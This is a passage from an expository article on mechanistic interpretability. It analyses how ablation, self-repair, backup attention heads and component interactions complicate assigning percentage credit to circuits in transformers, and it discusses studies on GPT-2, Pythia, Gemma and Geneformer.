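|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weight 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

Raising the weight alone adds 0.8 and raising the value alone adds 0.4, but raising both adds 4.4. This is the g × e example again, with two levels of each cause.

Components also interact through MLP blocks. The inputs to a neuron add up exactly, but the neuron then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and its output is typically near zero until the sum is large enough. A component that supplies half of the necessary input may therefore have almost no effect on the neuron's output unless another component supplies the rest.

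### Freezing the selections

Researchers can remove these interactions by holding some quantities fixed. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run a model once and record all its attention weights. They then run it again, using the recorded weights in place of the ones its heads would compute. If the model has a single attention layer and no MLP blocks, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so we can divide them into contributions that add up, like the forces on a particle.

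Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use the same idea on much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replace the MLP blocks with more interpretable features and freeze both the attention weights and the normalization. This gives them a graph of linear effects for each prompt. They can prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes and lose only 20 percent of "the behavior explained". That figure applies to the graph, and hence to the frozen version of the model.

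Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. One prompt used by Ameisen and colleagues asks for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". In the graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. They suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, an effect the method leaves out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention weights.

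Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, apply freezing to an unmodified transformer with a method called UNPACK. They observe that attention heads and MLP blocks both select from a collection of values and add up what they select. The selections are the attention weights in a head and the neurons' activations in an MLP block. UNPACK holds all the selections at their levels from the actual run, then traces credit from the direct contributions to the logit back through the model to the input tokens.

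Unlike the two earlier methods, UNPACK credits the components that influenced a selection, which requires dividing the credit for a product. A head's weight for a token depends on a query from the attending token and a key from the attended token. UNPACK gives a third of the credit to the components behind the query, a third to those behind the key and a third to those behind the value. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but the model's computation does not require it.

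Shares of a small total can also be enormous. If two components contribute +10 and −9, the total is 1, and their shares are 1,000 and −900 percent. Such shares would outweigh all the others after being passed back through many layers, so UNPACK limits how much any step can amplify them. In a small test without the limit, UNPACK's ranking of the input tokens was no better than chance.

With these choices, UNPACK works well on several tests. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen, Plaat and van Stein scored how strongly each component feeds into later ones, then cut off that communication and measured the damage. Within layers, the rank correlation between score and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for communication with attention heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for communication with MLP blocks. On the IOI task, when the ranking left out the heads in layer 0, UNPACK also identified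 the S-inhibition heads as the main influence on the name movers' queries, matching the 2022 circuit.

When UNPACK traced credit back from the S-inhibition heads, head 0.11 in layer 0 received 13.9 percent of it, even though the 2022 circuit doesn't include that head. Head 3.0, which detects the repeated name, received 4.4 percent. Chen, Plaat and van Stein then ran similar prompts with three different names, so no name was repeated. Head 3.0's share fell to 0.2 percent, while head 0.11's was 14.4 percent. They conclude that contribution and causal effect can differ, and compare the layer-0 heads to a constant that the model adds on every prompt.

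The comparison doesn't separate the two groups perfectly, because heads 0.1 and 0.10 belong to the circuit but kept most or all of their credit when the repetition disappeared. Head 0.11 might also be necessary on every prompt, despite this result. As with Jane's genes, the difference a head makes depends on the alternative. Such a head could make a large difference compared with an output of zero, but almost none compared with its own output on a prompt without a repeated name.

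### The gap between share lost and share recovered

The percentages that papers report for circuits usually come from ablation, so they measure how much difference a circuit makes. The share recovered measures the difference circuit C makes when everything else is ablated, and the share lost measures it when everything else works normally. In Northcott's notation, the two measures have the same cause and alternative but different background conditions W.

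To see exactly how the two are related, write R for the remainder, meaning all the components in N that aren't in C. In units of logit difference instead of percentages,

amount recovered = v(C) − v(∅)

amount lost = v(N) − v(R).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

amount lost − amount recovered = v(N) − v(C) − v(R) + v(∅).

The right-hand side is the interaction between the circuit and the remainder. We can check this by writing it as

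[v(N) − v(∅)] − [v(C) − v(∅)] − [v(R) − v(∅)],

which is the joint effect of C and R minus the effect of each by itself. To get percentages, divide everything by v(N) − v(∅).

The gap between the two shares reflects the interaction between the parts, not a measurement error, so researchers can learn from it without first choosing the "right" share. In the invented table in the opening section, the interaction is 5.0 − 3.8 − 4.0 + 1.0 = −1.8, which is −45 percent of the total effect of 4.0. This equals the 25 percent lost minus the 70 percent recovered.

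A positive interaction means the circuit and the remainder depend on each other, so the share lost is larger than the share recovered. A negative interaction means they can partly replace each other, so the share recovered is larger.

Swapping C and R leaves the formula unchanged, so the circuit and the remainder have the same gap. In the attention example, where the total effect is 4.4, restoring the weight alone recovers 18 percent of the effect, while ablating it loses 91 percent. Restoring the value alone recovers 9 percent, while ablating it loses 82 percent. The gap is 73 percentage points in both cases because it comes from the same interaction between the weight and the value. Assigning those points to either one would be arbitrary.

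This also explains why shares fail to add up to 100 percent. The share lost by ablating C is the share that R doesn't recover alone. If the interaction is i percent of the total effect, the two shares recovered add up to 100 − i percent and the two shares lost add up to 100 + i percent. In the attention example, i is 73, so the sums are 27 and 173 percent.

Four measurements are enough to find the interaction, even in a very large network. Anyone who has reported both shares using the same baseline and the same kind of ablation has already measured it.

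### When both parts are needed

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a tiny transformer that shows the possible extremes. Two attention heads feed one neuron, and the neuron reads the sum of their outputs. By changing the neuron's function, and in the last column also the strength of the second head, they obtained three different relationships:

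| | Both needed | Either suffices | Effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head works | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first works | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second works | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both work | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Share recovered by the first | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Share lost without the first | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In the "both needed" column, the neuron outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1. In the "either suffices" column, its output rises to 1 and then stops rising. The heads' outputs add up in all three columns before they reach the neuron, so we can infer very little about whether the behavior is additive from the fact that the residual stream is. The 40 percent in the last column is the only figure that doesn't depend on which share we mean.

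The pair of attention heads that lets a transformer continue a repeated sequence is a familiar example of parts that only work together. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again. A *previous-token head* marks the position of "Lovelace" with the information that "Ada" came just before it. At the second "Ada", an *induction head* attends to the position with that mark and copies the word there, "Lovelace". The induction head can't find the right position without the mark, and nothing else uses the mark.

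In an idealized model that has no other way to predict "Lovelace", each head alone recovers 0 percent of the behavior, and ablating either one loses 100 percent, so the behavior comes entirely from their interaction. A researcher who measured only the share recovered would conclude that neither head matters, and one who measured only the share lost would give each of them full credit. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as we would expect if the induction head needs an earlier head's output.

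The 0 percent for the induction head depends on what it means for a component to work normally. In the value function v(S), a component computes its output from whatever reaches it, including the outputs of ablated components. Some experiments instead paste in the output that the component had in an intact run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If we run the model on unrelated words and paste in the neuron's output from the intact run, the model predicts "Prize" again. The neuron would appear to be sufficient by itself, even though its pasted output depends on the copying that the head did in the intact run. An induction head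 would appear to be sufficient for the same reason.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes what may be a similar dependence in a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The study switched on the six heads of a circuit one after another. One head by itself reached 88.6 percent of the full model's score, though guessing scores 0.5 on this scale, so the share would be lower if measured from that baseline. Adding the fifth head raised the score from 0.909 to 0.947. The paper interprets this increase as evidence that the fifth head works only if the earlier four are present. That is plausible, but the increase alone isn't enough to show it, because a head with a fixed effect that didn't depend on the others would also raise the score when added fifth. Switching that head on first would be a better test.

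### When either part suffices

Wang and colleagues illustrated the opposite case with two identical circuits. In this case, the interaction is again as large as the whole behavior, but negative.

If two heads both write toward "Mary" in the residual stream, their contributions should add up, and removing one head should remove its contribution. Redundancy requires a later part of the model to stop responding to the extra input, or to compensate when some of it disappears.

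Whether the effects of two components add can depend on where in the network we measure them. An attention head gives each token a score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose it is choosing between two tokens, and two earlier heads each add 5 to the score of the right one. Without either earlier head, the right token gets a weight of 50 percent. With one, it gets 99.3 percent, and with both, 99.995 percent. One earlier head alone thus produces 98.7 percent of the total change in weight, and removing one of the two loses only 1.3 percent. The heads' effects on the weight are almost completely redundant, even though their effects on the score add exactly.

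Real networks contain both kinds of case, and we can look for them by damaging one connection at a time in a normal run, or by repairing one connection at a time in a run on an altered prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that when several components are all needed, damaging any one of them has an effect, but repairing only one does nothing. When any one component is enough, repairing one has an effect, but damaging one does not. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) relies on the same contrast. Where effects add, both experiments detect them.

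Chen, Yang and colleagues used this to sort the connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The connections that a component needs together mostly came from heads with different functions. Induction heads, for example, needed both previous-token heads and the heads that detect a repeated name. The interchangeable connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

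They then removed one or two connections of the same kind from a component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing a second jointly needed connection made little further difference. Removing one interchangeable connection changed the predictions very little, while removing two additive connections changed them clearly more than removing one. The sorting is approximate because it depends on how large an effect must be for a connection to count. If the damage experiment keeps many more connections than the repair experiment, some additive connections are mislabeled as jointly needed. To limit this, Chen, Yang and colleagues kept the same number in both experiments, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that every label is correct.

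The groups of connections classified as additive had the largest effect on the output. This is some evidence that adding up the connections' contributions accounts for much of what the circuit does. But it doesn't show that any particular connection acts independently of the others, just as a high additive share in genetics doesn't show that any particular gene does.

To compare single connections, they divided each group's effect equally among its members. If a component needs two connections and contributes 0.8 to the output, each gets 0.4. Neither experiment would produce 0.4. In the ideal case, damaging one connection loses the full 0.8, and repairing only one recovers nothing. An even split may be the fairest way to divide the credit, but the 0.4 comes from that choice rather than from anything either connection does.

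### Interactions that a zero gap can hide

When the share lost equals the share recovered, the circuit and the remainder add up on average. They may still not add up on any individual prompt. Suppose that on half of the prompts the model needs both C and R, while on the other half either one suffices. If the behavior scores 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, the averages are:

| Components working normally | Both needed | Either suffices | Average |
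|---|---|---|---|
| None (∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only R | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All (N) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, C recovers 50 percent of the behavior and ablating it loses 50 percent, so the interaction is 0.5 − 0.5, or zero. But neither share is 50 percent on any prompt, so it would be misleading to report that the circuit contributes half of the behavior. Calculating the interaction for each prompt before averaging would show this, because it is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest.

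The gap also doesn't measure interactions within the circuit. In the idealized model, if the circuit C contains both the previous-token head and the induction head, it recovers 100 percent of the behavior, and ablating it loses 100 percent. The gap is zero because the interaction between the heads is now inside C.

That is an advantage for a claim about the circuit as a whole. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement can account for almost all of the behavior no matter how much they interact. But this doesn't mean that each neuron has its own percentage of the result. In the idealized model, the two heads together account for 100 percent, but each head accounts for either 0 or 100 percent, depending on whether the other is working.

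## How large the interactions are: backup components and self-repair

The interactions in these idealized models are as large as the behavior itself. In real language models, they might be only a few percent of it. The share lost and the share recovered would then nearly agree, and Lewontin's objection would make little practical difference.

Most evidence about the size of these interactions comes from self-repair. When researchers ablate a component, later components change what they contribute, so part of the behavior survives.

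### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first known case in 2022, when they knocked out the name movers and measured only a small loss. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) contradicted that explanation in *The Hydra Effect* by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how much each layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. The logit should have fallen by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers may also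 need its output, but for most prompts and layers it fell by less.

In the examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it by less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

A toy model in the same paper shows why a small ablation effect is ambiguous. One component writes x, a later one writes a response f, and the output is x + f. If f is always −x, it cancels everything the earlier component writes, and the output is 0. If f is normally 0 but becomes x when the earlier component fails, the earlier component normally supplies the whole output, which is x. Ablating the earlier component leaves the output unchanged in both cases.

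McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should then credit the answer to the original layer or to the layers that compensate for its loss. In Sober's terms, the original layer contributed a lot to the answer but made little difference to it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the direct contribution lost by ablating a head minus the resulting drop in the correct word's logit. If ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit drops by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. On average, the models partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied too much between heads and between tokens for a single percentage to describe it. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

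Part of the repair comes from normalization, because ablating a head usually shrinks σ and so amplifies whatever remains. In many layers, normalization made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that depends on it subtracts 0.7, ablating the head removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

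They also saw the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text while the rest of the model was intact, so "backup" describes only these heads' role on IOI prompts.

### Eleven heads in GPT-2 small

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the three name movers and the eight backups interact. The intact model's logit difference, or margin, averaged 2.57 on their IOI prompts. They ablated heads by setting the outputs to zero:

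| Heads ablated | Sum of losses when ablated one at a time | Loss when ablated together | Joint loss as a share of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 11% |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 12% |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 51% |

The eleven single losses add up to 26 percent of the margin, but ablating all eleven heads together costs 51 percent. (These percentages divide by the intact margin, without subtracting a fully ablated baseline.)

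Ablating both groups while all the other heads work normally loses 1.30, which we take as their total effect. With the backups ablated, the name movers recover 1.30 − 0.30 = 1.00, or 77 percent of that effect. With the backups working, ablating the name movers loses only 0.28, or 22 percent. The backups have almost the same figures, 78 and 23 percent. The interaction between the two groups is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72, which is 55 percent of the total effect in size. It is therefore correct to say that the name movers explain 77 percent of the effect when the backups are ablated and 22 percent when they are working.

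Direct logit attribution gives a third answer, that the name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin in the intact model, or 98 percent of it. Ablating them removes this entire direct contribution, but the margin falls by only 0.28, so the rest of the model makes up for 89 percent of the loss.

The eight backups account for only about half of this. Their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, while the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about as much, from −0.77 to +0.39. A study of only the name movers and their official backups would therefore miss much of the repair.

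### Finding a backup that does nothing yet

Gong and colleagues designed a method, CoAx, to find such backups. Researchers first choose a set of primary components, here the name movers. CoAx then scores every other head by

(size of its effect with the primary set ablated) − (size of its effect in the intact model).

A head's effect is the change in all the logits when researchers ablate the head. The size of the effect is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit by the same amount has size zero, since it doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers can calculate the size without knowing the correct answer to each prompt.

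The reason for ablating the primary set first is that a backup may leave no trace in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a model whose output is, apart from a constant,

q + (1 − q) × b.

Here q is 1 when the primary components work and 0 when they don't, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so neither ablating the backup nor changing it slightly affects the output. The same is true of an irrelevant component, one that doesn't appear in the formula. If the two also have the same activation, any score based only on a component's activation, its single-ablation effect and the output's sensitivity to small changes in it must be the same for both. When q is 0, however, the backup supplies the whole output, so this is the case in which either part suffices.

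They also prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions: three involve one name mover, three involve two, and one involves all three. CoAx measures only their sum, so interactions in opposite directions can cancel.

Gong and colleagues tested CoAx by using it to rank the 141 heads that aren't name movers and checking where the eight known backups ranked. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. CoAx scored 0.941, the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665, and guessing would score 0.5. Four of the eight backups were in CoAx's top eight.

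CoAx has an advantage in that comparison because researchers specify which heads are the name movers. But a score computed with the same information from the damaged model alone reached just 0.758, so comparing the two states matters. The result also depends on which heads are missing. When Gong and colleagues ablated other trios whose loss did similar damage, CoAx's score fell to about 0.40.

Real backups can still be detected in an intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the name movers gives 0.93. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that treat each component separately. The real backups are also partly active while the name movers work, since ablating all eight backups then reduces the margin by 12 percent.

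Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads that CoAx picks carry out the repair. They ablated the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond. This lowered the margin by another 0.90. Holding the eight known backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. This is good evidence that CoAx finds heads that compensate, including some missing from the 2022 list.

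### Eight other models

No other model has a published list of backups to check against, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. In each model they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, used CoAx to choose ten more heads, and ablated all fourteen. In every model this did more damage than ablating the four induction heads with ten random heads, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22.5 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

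Random heads are a weak baseline, though. A standard attribution method that never ablates the primary set did slightly better than CoAx on average, with a mean ratio of 6.9 against 6.7. In three of the eight models, ablating the next ten induction heads did more damage than ablating the heads CoAx chose. The test also measures total damage, so a method can score well by choosing important heads, whether or not they are backups. It shows that CoAx finds important heads in many models, but not how strongly those heads interact.

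In a more direct test, Gong and colleagues compared each head's CoAx score with how much repair was lost when they prevented that head from responding, using four kinds of primary sets in GPT-2 small. The two agreed more often than not in 11 of 12 experiments, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Where effects nearly add

Some groups of heads interact less than the name movers and their backups. Gong and colleagues also ablated a random set of the same number of heads and describe the effects as approximately additive, meaning that the effects of ablating each head alone sum to roughly the effect of ablating them all together. They give no figures.

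This result deserves as much weight as the 1.30. If strong interactions were everywhere, a random set of heads should show them too. But most heads matter little for any one task, and a random set will rarely contain both a name mover and its backup. Additivity among random heads is therefore weak evidence of additivity within a circuit, because researchers choose a circuit's heads for working on the same task.

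Even within the circuit, some groups are nearly additive. Ablating the three name movers together causes a loss of 0.28, while their individual losses sum to 0.30. For the backups, the figures are 0.30 and 0.37. Almost all of the interaction is between the two groups, so studying either group alone would miss it.

The earlier studies suggest the same. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in their examples, one later attention layer compensated and the contributions of the rest hardly changed. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models don't repair the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads, although they didn't test this systematically. Lewontin's objection therefore applies more strongly to some parts of a network than to others, and a researcher has to ablate components jointly to find out which.

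The amount of self-repair also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text, on the IOI task. They ablated heads that copy the right name until their direct contribution had fallen by 0.5. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the margin ended up slightly higher than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the rest of the network restored only about a quarter of the loss, leaving the margin about 0.38 lower.

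Gupta and colleagues trace much of the difference to copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When the name-copying heads fail, the copy-suppression heads have less to suppress, so their effect weakens. They normally reduce the margin by about 1.1 in the smallest model but by only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has much less suppression to remove.

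A small net repair can hide large interactions. In another experiment on the 12-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues removed 0.85 of direct contribution, and the remaining attention heads (apart from the copy-suppression heads) together restored only 0.07. Yet when they prevented selected backup heads from responding, the loss grew by 0.30. The backup heads were compensating for the removal, but changes in other heads may have cancelled most of their effect.

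### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the units that compensate for an ablation already respond to the upstream signal in the intact model, and that ablation is one point on a continuous scale. Descriptions of self-repair often suggest instead that backups become active only after another component is damaged.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that support the right verdict, and then varied the core's signal. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

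(a + a′)/2 + λ × (a − a′)/2.

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 its activation is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1 it has the activation that belongs to the opposite verdict.

At each value of λ, they measured how much a later unit r contributed to the verdict, by replacing r's activation with its value on the partner statement. They then fitted the line

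contribution of r = own + γ × λ,

where "own" is what r contributes at λ = 0 and γ is its response to the core. In 68 of the 81 units that the core could reach, γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative in 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive in 16, which they call relays.

In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the fitted line for one counterweight puts its contribution to the verdict at roughly −0.9 when the core works normally, −0.2 when the core's signal is removed, and +0.5 when the signal is reversed. The line shows that the unit's contribution against the core shrinks as the core's signal weakens. If we only compared the model before and after removing the signal, we would just see the unit's contribution rise by 0.7 and might call that a repair.

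Of the 81 slopes, 68 differed from zero, but this doesn't show that the responses follow straight lines, because a curved response can also have a nonzero slope. To check the shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at three values of λ and predicted the responses at two values in between. The predictions were fairly good, with typical errors of about 9 percent of a unit's range, but a quadratic curve did clearly better, as did joining neighboring measurements. They acknowledge that the test establishes only that the response is smooth, not that it is straight. Beyond λ = −1, the responses leveled off and the lines no longer fit. The evidence is good that these units respond gradually, and a line is a reasonable approximation between −1 and 1.

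The components would not be additive even if the response were perfectly linear. Suppose a core adds 4 to the verdict score, a counterweight subtracts a quarter of whatever the core adds, and everything else adds 3. The score is then 4 − 1 + 3 = 6. Ablating the core lowers the score by 3, and ablating the counterweight raises it by 1. If these effects were additive, ablating both would lower the score by 2. It actually lowers the score by 3, because the counterweight subtracts nothing once the core is gone.

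### What a core share of 53 percent means

Ahmad and colleagues report that the core accounts for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict, depending on the model. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, a single neuron accounts for 53 percent, and intervening on it lowers the score from 7.78 to 3.67.

"More than half" is misleading because the intervention sets λ to −1, which reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it. If the neuron were the only source of the verdict, reversing it would turn a score of 7.78 into about −7.78, and the formula would give it a share of 200 percent, not 100. If the score changes linearly between λ = 1 and λ = −1, removing the signal would lower the score by half as much as reversing it, or 26 to 28 percent in the four models.

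The coupling complicates the figure further, because the other units can still respond. In the invented example, we get three different figures for the same core, depending on how we intervene. Removing the core's signal lowers the score from 6 to 3, a loss of 50 percent. If we also hold the counterweight at −1, the score falls to 2, a loss of 67 percent. Reversing the signal and letting the counterweight respond gives −4 + 1 + 3 = 0, a loss of 100 percent.

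So the 53 to 57 percent is the effect of reversing the core after every counterweight and relay has responded. Counterweights reduce the figure and relays increase it. It is a legitimate measure of causal strength in Northcott's sense, relative to a stated alternative, but it isn't those one or two neurons' share of the verdict.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The CoAx paper describes backups as dormant components that a failure activates, while Ahmad and colleagues deny that anything is recruited. The two accounts are mathematically compatible. In the formula q + (1 − q) × b, with b equal to 1, the backup contributes 1 − q, which is a straight line in q with an "own" value of 1 and a slope of −1. The backup is dormant when the primary components work, because it then contributes nothing, and it contributes everything when they fail. Its coupling to them is the same in both cases,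 so nothing is recruited.

Gong and colleagues' own measurements also look gradual. They weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much ablating a single backup then cost, averaged over the eight. The cost rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, in almost equal steps. A backup that waited for complete failure would have stayed flat and then jumped. (Averages can hide jumps that individual heads make at different points.)

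Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on the IOI circuit by varying the signal of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Of the ten later heads in the circuit, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. This is consistent with much of the repair being a release of suppression, and it may explain why heads outside the backup list do so much of the compensating in Gong and colleagues' data.

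The picture fits the backups less well. They already help the right answer in the intact model, so they have no opposition to reduce, and a negative slope means that they help more when the name movers help less. Two of the seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues count as backups had slopes too close to zero to detect. One of them, head 10.6, is Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they ablated the name movers. The two papers' results for this head differ, although their experiments aren't equivalent. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover working and measured the head's total effect instead of its direct contribution.

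Gupta and colleagues found another difference between backups and copy-suppression heads. They removed the name mover heads' output only from what selected later heads read. The backup heads' contribution then showed almost no increase, although it had grown after a full ablation. The backups seem to respond mainly to changes that the loss causes in other components, so a connection drawn between a name mover and a backup may represent several steps.

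The disagreement is about what the model is like before ablation. Most of the evidence suggests that Ahmad and colleagues are right that its components are already coupled, and that Gong and colleagues are right that a component's ordinary effect can fail to reveal this coupling.

### Interactions in a model of single cells

Strong interactions also occur in transformers other than language models. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in individual cells, with genes as its tokens. The components were features from a sparse autoencoder. For each of eight chosen triplets, Kendiukhov ablated the features singly, in pairs and all together, and measured the effects on features in a later layer.

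In 94.1 percent of 5,000 measurements, the joint effect of the three ablations was smaller than the sum of their single effects. It was about equal to the sum in 5.8 percent and larger in 0.14 percent, or seven cases. On average, the effect of ablating two features together was 74 percent of the sum of their single effects, and for three related features it was 59 percent.

When either of two parts suffices, the joint loss is larger than the sum of the single losses, as with the name movers and their backups. The joint loss is smaller than the sum, as in Geneformer, when a later feature needs both parts. Kendiukhov calls the Geneformer result redundancy and concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once, but the smaller joint loss suggests something closer to the opposite.

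The effects may also overlap because a later feature's activation can't fall below zero, so once one ablation has turned it off, a second can't reduce it further. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Seven of the eight triplets also came from features with related biological functions, so their effects were more likely to overlap than those of randomly chosen features.

Whatever the mechanism, the effects in Geneformer are clearly not additive. The individual effects of three related features sum to about 170 percent of their joint effect. For the eleven heads in GPT-2 small, the sum is 52 percent of the joint effect.

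## How the method of removal changes the percentage

Wang and colleagues, who replaced the three name movers' outputs with averages, saw the logit difference fall by 5 percent, while Gong and colleagues, who replaced them with zeros, saw it fall by 11 percent. (Their prompts also differed, so the replacement may not explain the whole gap.)

Researchers can't remove a head without putting something in its place, so its contribution is always a comparison between its actual output and a replacement they choose. In Northcott's formula for causal strength, the replacement is the alternative, C₀.

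### What goes in the component's place

With zero ablation, the component adds nothing to the residual stream. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary choice of replacement value. If a head wrote roughly the same large vector on every training prompt, later components will have adapted to it, and removing it may damage much more than the behavior under study.

Miller and colleagues explain that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the averaged prompts and keeps information that stays constant. Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt. This is a value the component actually produces, but it also brings in information about the other prompt.

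Researchers have also added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's tokens and used the resulting outputs as replacements. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can still find the right answer.

Suppose a head adds 6 to the logit difference on one prompt, 4 on average, and 2 on a prompt with the opposite answer, and that no later component responds to it. On the first prompt, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 6, mean ablation by 2, and resampling from the opposite prompt by 4. Mean ablation and resampling correspond to λ = 0 and λ = −1 on the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues. The three results differ even though nothing interacts, so even perfect additivity, which would answer Lewontin's main objection, doesn't settle how much the head contributes.

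The choice of the other prompt also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Substituting outputs from "The Louvre is in" reveals which components deal with the landmark, while using outputs from an Italian translation reveals which components represent the language and may not disturb recall of the fact.

### Heads or connections, and which score

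Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation, and find that seven earlier studies used seven different combinations. Besides the replacement value, researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and which token positions to ablate. They also choose whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

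Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives. Many circuits are sets of connections, but researchers often test them by keeping whole components, including connections that the circuit leaves out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues compared this test with keeping only the circuit's connections, using a copying task in five Pythia models. Keeping all the components' outgoing connections raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Keeping them can also lower the score, as it did when Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit. The extra connections should raise the score if on balance they support the right answer, and lower it if they oppose it.

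The percentage also depends on the choice of score. Adding 2 to a logit difference of −1 raises the probability of the right name, compared with the wrong one, from 27 to 73 percent. Adding 2 to a logit difference of 5 raises it only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent. Two heads that each add 2 to the logit difference can therefore be perfectly additive when measured by logit difference but interact strongly when measured by probability. Accuracy is cruder still, because a head gets credit only if it changes which answer ranks first.

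Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because the components' contributions to it mostly add up. But a corrupted model often favors the wrong answer, so an intervention that just breaks the model can improve the logit difference by making that answer less likely. They therefore recommend also checking the right and wrong answers separately.

### Damaging a normal run and restoring a corrupted one

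Damaging one component at a time misses interchangeable components, and restoring one at a time in a corrupted run (a run on an altered prompt) misses components that are needed together. Chen and colleagues show the consequences in a small circuit that contains both kinds. Suppose the model scores one point if A1 and A2 both work, and another point if at least one of A3 and A4 works. The intact model scores 2.

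| Component | Points lost when only it is damaged | Points gained when only it is restored |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 1 |
| A4 | 0 | 1 |

The two experiments find lists of components that have nothing in common, although all four components belong to the mechanism.

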